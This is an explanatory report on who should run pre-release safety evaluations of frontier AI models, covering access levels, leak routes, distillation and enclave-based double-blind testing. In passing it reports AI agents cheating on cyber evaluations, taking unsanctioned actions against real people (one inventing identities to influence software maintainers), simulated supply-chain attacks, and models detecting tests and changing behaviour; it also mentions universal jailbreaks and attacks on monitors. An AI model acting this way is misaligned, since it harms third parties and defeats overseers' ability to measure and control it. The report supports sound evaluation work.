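# Domestic or Foreign Safety Evaluation of Frontier AI: Confidentiality, Cost and Mutual Recognition

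## What a frontier safety evaluation is and who carries it out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A safety evaluation tests whether such a model can cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into a power company's computers, or whether its safeguards work. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models. Since late 2023 governments have run them too, through national institutes, which are government-backed bodies that examine AI models, sometimes before the public can use them. Most of the argument about who should do the testing concerns this early stage, called pre-release evaluation. Any government can open an account and test a model once it is on sale, but before then its testers must be given access.

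The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models. People nearly everywhere use these models, so a government that wants to know what a new one can do either examines it with its own staff or relies on another country's evaluation.

### One evaluation from start to finish

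An evaluation begins with an agreement between the developer and the government, because neither the British government nor the American federal government can oblige a developer to show it an unreleased model. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, NIST receives major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release under its agreements with them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release testing, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

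The detailed terms are mostly private, but an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026 gives some idea of them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. In return, they would get intellectual property protection, nondisclosure rules and precautions against insiders. Officials finalised the scheme in August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that they had not published it as of 10 September.

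The developer then typically gives the evaluator a private connection to a snapshot, a frozen copy of a model that may still be changing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in this way in 2025. The model released to the public may differ slightly from the snapshot tested.

Then the test runs. UK AISI described its routine in October 2024, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, as a set of tiers, with worrying results in one triggering the next:

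- Light testing is automated. Scripts put large sets of questions and tasks to the model, and a second AI model grades the answers against marking schemes that experts have written. The runs take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a write-up.
- Standard testing adds people who work by hand to draw out more of what the model can do and to invent new attacks on its safeguards. This takes another one to two weeks.
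- Elevated testing brings in full teams of specialists and sometimes trials with human volunteers. It can take several weeks.

The institute called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards, and the timings are two years old. Still, by those timings, evaluating a model alarming enough to need all three tiers would probably take longer than a 30-day window.

Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with better instructions, extra training, or software that lets it use tools and try again. Testers who skip this step will report that a model is safer than it is. The problem has grown as models have started working as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. In 2026 UK AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability,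 and it found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations (*Updates on AISI's work*). Someone therefore has to check how a model got its score. Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber test that year, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

The evaluator then reports to the developer, who can use the findings to repair safeguards before release. For example, if testers found a way of wording requests that gets past a filter, the developer can block it. The evaluator does not pass or fail the model. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for evaluations to certify a model as safe, and the developer still decides whether to release it. The Commons committee was uneasy about this because a voluntary arrangement does not force a company to act when its own assessment is more favourable than the government's.

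The last step is to publish the results or withhold them. UK AISI has published cyber results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding hazardous datasets and the details of successful attacks. The early US agreements made no provision for public transparency. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the US institute had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

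### The main kinds of test

Cyber tests measure whether a model can attack computer systems. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent must find a piece of text (the flag) hidden in a target system. These challenges are easy to score automatically because the agent either finds the flag or does not. Harder versions combine many steps into a simulated attack on a whole network.

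Evaluators use biological and chemical tests to assess whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so they use indirect tests. They may ask the model expert-level questions, or run an uplift study, which compares people attempting a harmless but related task with the model's help to people who have only an internet search. Experts must judge how well the harmless task predicts the harmful one.

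Tests for loss of control look for a model that acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, placed in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on.)

Safeguard tests are attempts to break the protections that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's defences across many requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

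Classified knowledge matters mainly for cyber, biological and chemical tests, and even there it helps less with measuring a model's skill than with judging how dangerous that skill is. An evaluator can establish from open materials that a model finds a certain class of software flaw. An intelligence service, unlike a university, may know whether that ability was all a particular hostile group lacked. UK AISI similarly said in 2024 that detailed work on pathways to harm often needs highly sensitive information about who might do what.

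American institutions reflect this division. The civilian institute leads unclassified evaluations in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The June order added a separate, classified process for measuring cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold. Tests of safeguards and loss of control seem to need far less official secrecy, judging by how much of its method UK AISI publishes. A foreign evaluator can therefore do those tests about as well as a domestic one, given equal access to the model.

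### How much the evaluator can see

Equal access is a demanding condition. Access ranges from black-box, the shallowest level, to white-box, the deepest, with useful levels in between. Access to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, matters a great deal because anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Access level | What the evaluator can do | A test possible at this level |
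|---|---|---|
| Prompts only (black-box) | Send requests, as a customer would | Try to talk the model past its safeguards |
| Prompts without safeguards | Use a version with refusals and filters switched off | Measure how much the model knows about handling a dangerous pathogen |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, without seeing the weights | Check whether extra training brings back an ability the developer tried to remove |
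| Weights and internals (white-box) | Inspect the weights and the model's internal activity as it works | Look for signs that the model is hiding an ability during tests |

Shallow access, such as being able only to send prompts to a model, is better for finding danger than for ruling it out. A tester who gets the model to plan an attack has shown that it is dangerous. If the attempt fails, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or has it behind a safeguard that a more patient attacker would break.

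Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with more confident conclusions requiring deeper access. This includes access to company records and interviews with staff, as well as to the model. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

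### The institutes and what they can demand

UK AISI was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

The American body has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The newest name appears on NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the Associated Press was using it by 8 November 2026. Documents from as late as July 2026 call the same organisation CAISI. CAISSI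 also works through voluntary agreements, and the June order expressly rules out interpreting its testing scheme as a licence requirement for new models.

The European Union's AI Office is the exception, because under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act it may evaluate a general-purpose model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. They apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

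The office's power is limited. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can step in when a company has supplied insufficient information, or when the office's panel of scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk. This looks more like a power to investigate than a standing right to evaluate each model before release, and it is less clear how much it helps with a model not yet sold in Europe.

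Britain has been considering something similar. In October 2026 ministers proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). A legal right to test a model is of little use if the developer can stay out of the country, and a company would lose less business by staying out of Britain than by staying out of the whole EU.

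The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) identifies risks, develops evaluation methods with industry and universities, and builds datasets and tools. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists these tasks but does not mention any power to demand a model.

All four belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. China is not a member. The Network issues guidance on how to test models, and some members have run tests together, but membership does not give them the right to see anyone's models.

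### What makes an evaluator foreign

A domestic evaluator is under the jurisdiction of the developer's home country, and a foreign evaluator is under another country's. For example, suppose an American company invites British officials to test its new model on the company's machines in its London office, and the officials take away only their notes. They are a foreign evaluator because they answer to British ministers and courts, and the US government cannot order them to hand over the notes or keep quiet about them. If the company's London employees run the same tests without the officials, the company is testing its own model and there is no outside evaluator.

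An evaluator's office location does not by itself determine whether it is domestic or foreign. UK AISI has an office in San Francisco, and its staff there are still a foreign evaluator, although less clearly so because American law applies to people who work in California. Among developers, Google DeepMind is hard to classify because its headquarters are in London and its owner, Alphabet, is in the United States. Both governments have testing arrangements with Google DeepMind, and each could argue that its evaluation is the domestic one.

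In practice governments seem to look at who owns the company. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies" in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

Being foreign is an obstacle for an evaluator only when the developer or its government controls access to the model. American evaluators are foreign when they examine Chinese models, but CAISSI needed no agreement with the Chinese company Z.ai to assess GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026, because Z.ai had published the weights for anyone to download.

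### Four positions a country can be in

The United States has leading developers and its own institute, CAISI. American officials can expect to see important models early, so their open question is whether to give anyone else access, and on what terms. CAISI is hardly neutral on this because its mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

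Britain has a strong institute but no leading developer except DeepMind. Its testers may be as good as any, but they work on other countries' products and need permission to do so. To keep getting that permission, Britain has to stay useful enough or gain enough leverage.

South Korea has mid-sized developers and a small institute, Korea AISI. Korean officials have to decide whether Korean companies should trust a more experienced foreign institute with their unreleased models or wait for Korea AISI to develop the skills to evaluate them. They also have to decide what to do about the American models that Koreans use, over which they have no more control than British officials have.

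Most countries have neither leading developers nor an institute. Their governments can download and test open-weight models if they can find qualified people. For other models, they depend on what evaluators in other countries choose to publish, so they lose the most when an institute stops publishing.

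## What can leak during an outside evaluation

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model gives them access to something its rivals would pay for. This creates a risk of technology leakage, in which the developer's protected know-how, model weights or unreleased capabilities reach someone unauthorized to have them. That risk is the most obvious reason to keep evaluation in the developer's home country. A test can also reveal the evaluator's secrets to the developer.

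### What each side can lose

A model's weights are the most valuable thing a developer could lose. A position paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights gets the finished model for almost nothing and can train away its safeguards.

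Knowledge of a model's architecture (its internal design) and training methods is harder to steal all at once, because it is spread across many documents and people. But it stays valuable for longer, since a rival can use it to build its own next model.

Safeguard designs are sensitive because knowing what a filter looks for makes it easier to write a request that gets past it. Outside testers sometimes work closely with these defences. In July 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute described how it had attacked the monitors that frontier companies run internally. If details of a successful attack leak, the public is also at risk until the developer repairs the safeguard.

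An evaluation can also leak what the new model can do. Suppose it can find serious flaws in a widely used operating system. A rival that learns this knows that such a model can be built, and a hostile intelligence service knows which software to search for flaws. Launch plans, such as the date and price, matter less and stop being secret on launch day. They are also nearly impossible to hide from an evaluator, who can guess from the request to test that a release is near.

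Evaluators mainly need to protect their test questions. A developer that has seen them can train its model to answer them, and the model will then score well without being any safer. Government evaluators may also have classified knowledge to protect. UK AISI says one advantage of government evaluation is the ability to build national security information into tests. But if a tester asks in detail about one unusual way of making a toxin, anyone who reads the question learns that officials are worried about it.

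Where the model runs largely determines whose secrets are at greater risk. In a black-box test, the model normally runs on the developer's computers, so the developer receives every test question and could keep a copy. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer complies. If the developer hands over the weights and the evaluator runs the model itself, the questions stay private but the weights could leak.

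An evaluation can also leak information about the evaluator to the model under test. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer system). Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. When the model behind an agent runs on a developer's servers, whatever the agent reads passes through those servers.

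### What each level of access exposes

The table uses the access levels from the previous section. Entries in the right-hand column apply when the model runs on the developer's computers, unless otherwise noted.

| Access level | What the developer exposes | What the evaluator exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only (black-box) | New capabilities, a hint of the launch date, weak spots in the safeguards, and outputs that a rival could train on | Every question it sends |
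| Prompts without safeguards | The same, plus dangerous answers that the public version would refuse to give | Questions about weapons and attacks, which are the likeliest to draw on classified knowledge |
| Fine-tuning | The same, plus how easily further training removes the safeguards | Its training examples as well as its questions |
| Weights and internals (white-box) | The weights, the architecture and any safeguards trained into the model | Little, if the model runs on the evaluator's own computers |

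None of these levels automatically reveals how the developer trained the model or how its separate filters work. An evaluator can learn this only from documents and staff, and Brundage and colleagues want that kind of access for deeper audits.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the risks. It came from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, civil society and government. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and its members and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, whose own models are also tested by outsiders, supported the project.

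The taskforce used three broad levels of access: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box covers the middle ground, such as fine-tuning or seeing the model's raw reasoning. Within these levels the paper separates seven types of access:

- the model's outputs
- reading its internals
- altering its internals
- its configuration, such as the standing instructions it receives
- training and evaluation data
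- the tools and networks connected to it
- the hardware it runs on

Each type of access is then rated by how much it would help an attacker. The ratings cover theft of the model, reconstruction of it from knowledge of how the developer made it, tampering, and ways past the safeguards. They also cover accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that stays open after the test ends. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that type of access, "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main factor, and "low" means it contributes little.

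Access to a model's outputs is rated a medium risk for theft, because a rival can train on them, and a high risk for getting past the safeguards. Read access to the model's internals is rated a high risk for theft. Permission to alter the internals is rated the riskiest overall, because an attacker could plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Evaluation data and results are among the least risky, but they are still rated a high risk for accidental exposure.

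These are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their examples do not come from evaluations. They excluded testing by government regulators and law enforcement, so their findings apply to national institutes only by analogy. They rated types of access but did not compare the risks of foreign and domestic evaluators.

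To guard against theft, the paper suggests session logs, security screening of evaluators' staff, environments from which nobody can export data, and contracts that require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards. It also suggests making login credentials expire automatically and banning evaluators from logging outputs in a form suited to training another model. For the field as a whole, it recommends common names for access levels, shared standards for granting and withdrawing access, and a way to pool incident reports. When RUSI presented the paper on its website, it put another recommendation first, that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation.

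Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list. Most of the procedural controls and all of the contractual ones are joint responsibilities. A developer can therefore set up many of the strongest barriers itself, such as logins that expire on a set date, and these work the same way in London as in Washington. But it may find staff screening and contracts harder to check or enforce abroad.

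### The routes out

The simplest way for information to leak is through a dishonest insider. An evaluator's employee could copy transcripts or, with deep enough access, the model's weights. A developer's own staff can do this too, and they usually have access to more. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the computing platform Google uses to train AI.

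Stolen credentials can cause a leak even if everyone inside is honest. In 2025 attackers stole access tokens for Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take large volumes of data. An evaluator's login to an unreleased model would similarly give a thief access to that model.

Attackers could also break into the evaluator's systems and steal whatever it keeps. This may include transcripts, dangerous answers, working attacks on safeguards and, after a white-box test, perhaps the weights. Evaluators can limit the damage by deleting what they no longer need and checking their systems for vulnerabilities. In July 2026, UK AISI described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations.

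Information can leak through carelessness, without an attacker. An evaluator might describe an attack on a safeguard before the developer has fixed it, or publish a score from which rivals can learn about an upcoming model. It might also leave a folder open to the public. One of Anthropic's contractors did this with a list of websites for workers to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, although nobody has reported any malicious use of the list.

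A court, a parliamentary committee or an intelligence service might also order an evaluator to hand over what it holds. A national institute is already part of its government, so a minister may be able to get the material by asking, without a formal order. Hurel and colleagues do not list this risk separately, and there is no public example of it happening to an AI evaluator.

The evaluator's nationality matters more here than for the other routes. American officials who want to know about an American model can press the developer directly, so an American evaluator's notes would add fairly little. British officials have much less leverage over that developer, so their own institute's notes might be their best source.

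The remaining route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is the only way to copy much of a model's ability after the shallowest kind of test, in which the evaluator sees only the model's outputs.

### Leaks and lapses so far

No developer's secrets are publicly known to have leaked through a national institute or a company hired to evaluate models, but leaks through other third parties have been documented.

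The most serious leak began in February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues describe the researchers' purpose as safety and security work, so this is the closest case to a leak through an evaluator. But Meta gave researchers copies of the weights, while a modern pre-release evaluation usually connects evaluators to a model that stays with the developer.

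The more recent case was in April 2026, when a handful of people in a private chat group got into Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model, on the day the company announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access, together with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, to guess where the model was. According to The Next Web, they kept using it regularly, and Anthropic was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems. Neither account suggests that they copied the weights. An evaluator with a private connection to an unreleased model is in much the same position as that contractor.

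The lack of a known leak through an evaluator is mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if companies had to report leaks, but Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive system for making AI security incidents public. An evaluator might not notice a leak, and a developer that did notice one might prefer not to disclose it.

Evaluators have also had serious security failures of a different kind. In 2026 a misconfiguration left some machines used for testing Anthropic's models connected to the live internet, although the prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had reached outside systems, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). ComplexDiscovery, which carried the same article, reported that Irregular,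 a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, operated those test environments. Irregular also ran the environments in an incident that Meta disclosed and in another involving OpenAI.

UK AISI's failure in the cyber test mentioned in the previous section began when it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models then took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain real open-source software. UK AISI found no resulting harm and said that no model had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI stressed that its models had been running with reduced safeguards, unlike in ordinary use.

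No developer is reported to have lost secrets in these incidents, but they are relevant to leakage because an evaluator that does not know a machine is online cannot be sure what is leaving it. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and overhauled its security with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

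### How an evaluation compares with a distillation campaign

Comparing the size of a black-box test with that of known distillation campaigns gives a rough idea of whether someone who obtained the test transcripts could use them to copy the model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* shows that the scale of the alleged collection differed greatly among the companies.

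For the evaluation side, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives a total of 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and perform illicit tasks, spread over 22 models. That comes to about 82,000 attempts per model. If each attempt counts as one exchange, the comparison looks like this:

| Set of outputs | Exchanges | Multiple of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One model's share of UK AISI's attempts | about 82,000 | 1 |
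| DeepSeek's campaign | more than 150,000 | about 2 |
| Moonshot's campaign | more than 3.4 million | about 40 |
| MiniMax's campaign | more than 13 million | about 160 |

The evaluation is about half of one percent of the size of the three campaigns combined, but more than half the size of DeepSeek's alone. So it isn't safe to argue that an evaluation produces too little text to be worth stealing.

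The content of the text is more reassuring, because DeepSeek wanted Claude's reasoning, whereas UK AISI's testers were attacking safeguards. The 1.8 million attempts produced about 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly 2,800 per model. Most of the other answers were presumably refusals or harmless replies, which would teach a rival little about writing software or solving hard problems.

Tests of agents can produce many more exchanges, because an agent may go back and forth with the model many times in a single run. If each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed had contained 100 exchanges, a number chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 14 million, close to the size of the three campaigns combined. Those runs covered several models, so no single model would account for all of it. But the transcripts would show capable models working through long technical tasks, which is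 what Moonshot and MiniMax were collecting.

It also matters whether the evaluator can see the model's raw reasoning. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) listed extracting reasoning among the more advanced distillation tactics. It accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024. Anthropic's own count had reached seven Chinese labs by October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

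These companies used ordinary accounts, cloud services and resellers to query models that were already on sale, so they didn't need an evaluator. Stolen evaluation transcripts would give a distiller a head start of perhaps a few weeks before release, and possibly some answers the public version would refuse to give. The transcripts are worth protecting, especially when a model is unusually dangerous, but barring evaluators would do very little to stop distillation.

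### The argument against foreign evaluators

People who worry about leakage abroad do not always spell out their reasoning. It needs three premises:

1. Useful tests require access that reveals something worth protecting.
2. A foreign evaluator adds risk beyond that of a domestic one.
3. Safeguards cannot remove the added risk at an acceptable cost.

If all three hold, a developer has good reason to keep foreign evaluators away from its unreleased models. The third depends on technical methods such as hardware enclaves, which the next section covers. The other two can be tested against the evidence above.

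#### Do useful tests require revealing access?

An outside evaluation must reveal some confidential information, because if a capability test works, the evaluator learns about unreleased capabilities. It is harder to say whether the evaluator also needs to see what the developer guards most closely, above all the model's weights.

Experts increasingly favour giving evaluators deeper access to models. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a RUSI event in May 2026 thought tests run mainly through an ordinary programming interface (API) were becoming less adequate. One reason is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. To catch this, evaluators may need to see a model's raw reasoning and the patterns of activity inside it.

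Some useful tests reveal less. Evaluators can often find a danger using prompts alone, and they need deep access mainly to rule one out. Even then, they don't have to take any information away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

Companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, penetration testers (people hired to break into their computer systems) and potential buyers, who may well be competitors. They evidently accept some exposure when they want what the outsider has to offer. So although a foreign evaluator will learn something sensitive, this is a weaker argument against using one than it first seems. Many tests also don't require access to the model's weights.

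#### Does a foreign evaluator add risk?

Adding a second evaluator increases the risk of a leak whether that evaluator is foreign or domestic. Suppose each evaluator has a 1 percent chance of leaking something important, independently of the others. A developer that uses one evaluator then runs a 1 percent risk, and a developer that uses two runs a risk of just under 2 percent. To show that an evaluator's being foreign changes the risk, one has to compare it with an equally competent domestic evaluator.

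For most of the routes, it seems to matter little whether the evaluator is domestic or foreign. The risk of stolen passwords, break-ins and careless publication depends on how well an organisation protects itself. The failures of 2026 came from network settings and test design, which a domestic evaluator can get wrong just as easily. A well-run foreign institute is probably safer than a badly run domestic one.

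American developers have accepted some foreign testing, including by Irregular, which is in Tel Aviv, and by UK AISI, which has examined American models since its early days. In September the White House asked that American agencies see new models before UK AISI, but it did not cite leakage as the reason. A senior official said, in remarks reported by Stan, that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Officials may have had other, unstated worries, but the reason they gave concerns the order in which governments see a model, and would apply even if UK AISI never leaked anything.

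Three differences remain between foreign and domestic evaluation. The foreign government may compel or request disclosure, as described above. The developer may find it harder to get justice after a leak, since it would have to rely on foreign courts and prosecutors. And the developer's government cannot vet the evaluator's staff as it would vet its own. Nobody has published an estimate of how much these differences add to the risk.

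The risks also vary with the countries involved. Britain is a close ally of the United States and, apart from Google DeepMind, has no leading developer that would benefit from American secrets. A Chinese state evaluator would pose a greater risk to an American company. The three US agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, so the company would have little reason to trust Chinese officials to keep its transcripts from its rivals.

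A South Korean developer that mainly fears leaks to rivals may be safer with a British evaluator than an American one. An American institute has extensive experience, but American companies are among the developer's strongest competitors.

The added risk also depends on the depth of access. If British officials send prompts to a model on an American company's servers, their government can demand at most the prompts, answers and notes from them. If the company has copied the weights onto the officials' computers, their government could take the model itself.

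## Testing a model without handing over its secrets

The remaining premise in the argument against foreign evaluators is that safeguards cannot remove the added risk at an acceptable cost. Most of that risk comes from the evaluator's government, which might demand whatever its institute holds, and from the difficulty of vetting and suing people abroad. The most useful safeguards therefore keep secrets from reaching the evaluator at all, since a government cannot demand from its institute what the institute never had.

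### Ordinary precautions

Many precautions need no special technology. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, list lengthy legal agreements, secure physical facilities and limits on the questions outsiders may ask. They consider these hard to use on a large scale. Each precaution leaves something exposed:

| Precaution | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
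|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's servers | The weights and internal design | The evaluator's questions, and any answers the evaluator records |
| Testing in a room on the developer's premises | The transcripts as well, if they stay in the room | The questions, the testers' methods and whatever the testers remember |
| Limited logins that expire | The model, once the test is over | Everything the login can reach until then |
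| A promise not to retain prompts | The questions, if the developer keeps its word | The questions, if it doesn't |
| Vetted staff | Both sides, against dishonest insiders | Anything a thief can steal or a government can demand |
| Confidentiality agreements | Both sides, through the threat of a lawsuit | Anything that has already leaked |

Running the test on the developer's own servers provides most of the protection. It protects the weights equally well from British and American evaluators, and the developer doesn't need a foreign court to enforce it. Contracts and vetting are weaker across a border. A British minister who wants an institute's notes may not feel bound by an agreement the institute signed with an American company.

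These precautions protect the evaluator less, because its questions reach the developer's machines in readable form. Developers can promise "zero data retention", meaning they will not store what a customer sends. But Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence that the software enforces the promise. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for customers, and some affected requests were supposed to be under zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies, then removed 125 connections from its list of those eligible for zero retention.

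A frontier developer may keep its promises to a national institute better than these companies did, but the institute would find it hard to tell. It could plant decoys, as the security researcher HD Moore did when he put fake secrets into prompts and watched for anyone who used them. This method reveals a leak only after someone uses the fake secrets.

### Does an evaluator need secrets?

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne believe that outside evaluation cannot work properly unless it protects both sides' privacy. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> the information the evaluator needs from the owner. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, P<sub>E</sub> is the information the evaluator wants to keep from the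 owner, and R<sub>M</sub> is the information the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual when both P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are non-empty.

The first overlap arises because evaluators want to inspect the model's internals, which owners want to hide. The second arises because an owner needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to check is to watch everything the evaluator sends, including test questions the owner has no real need to read.

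A developer can train on leaked questions by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Knowing a test's method can also be enough to game it. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and changed how the car behaved. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne observe that an AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout. Evaluators also have little power to insist on privacy, since a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part.

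Some benchmark makers already take precautions against this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

The paper answers two objections. The first is that secret tests are hard for anyone else to check, so a bad evaluator could go unnoticed. The authors suggest that an accreditation body could inspect evaluators, and that tests in less sensitive fields could be more open. The second is that developers know their models best and can help evaluators. Anthropic said after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. The authors would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators waste time rediscovering what the developer knows.

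Many tests do not need to be hidden from the developer. If a tester's prompts get past a model's safeguards, the safeguards have failed even if the developer was reading the prompts. The developer also needs to see the successful attack to fix the weakness. A question that leaks after a test cannot change that test's score, but it can no longer be relied on in the next one. An evaluator with enough staff could avoid this problem by writing new questions each time.

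The argument is much stronger for a fixed set of questions that an evaluator wants to reuse for years, because comparing one model with the next depends on asking the same questions. It is strongest for questions that contain classified information, because no one can undo a leak. A government would be especially reluctant to send those questions to a foreign company's servers.

### How mutual secrecy works

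Under mutual secrecy, the evaluator never sees the model and the developer never sees the test questions. Supporters also call this double-blind evaluation. It relies on a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues describe roughly the following procedure.

1. **One side sets up the enclave.** It rents or provides a machine with suitable chips. This side can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special power over it. The chips encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that they create at startup and destroy at shutdown.

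2. **Both sides check the software.** This step is called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that would change if anyone altered the code. The chip signs a list of these fingerprints with a secret key derived from numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. Each side checks the signature, then compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expected. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical program, anyone can work out what the fingerprints should be.

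3. **The model and the questions go in encrypted.** Each side sends its material through a channel that ends inside the enclave. Neither the other side nor the cloud company can read it on the way.

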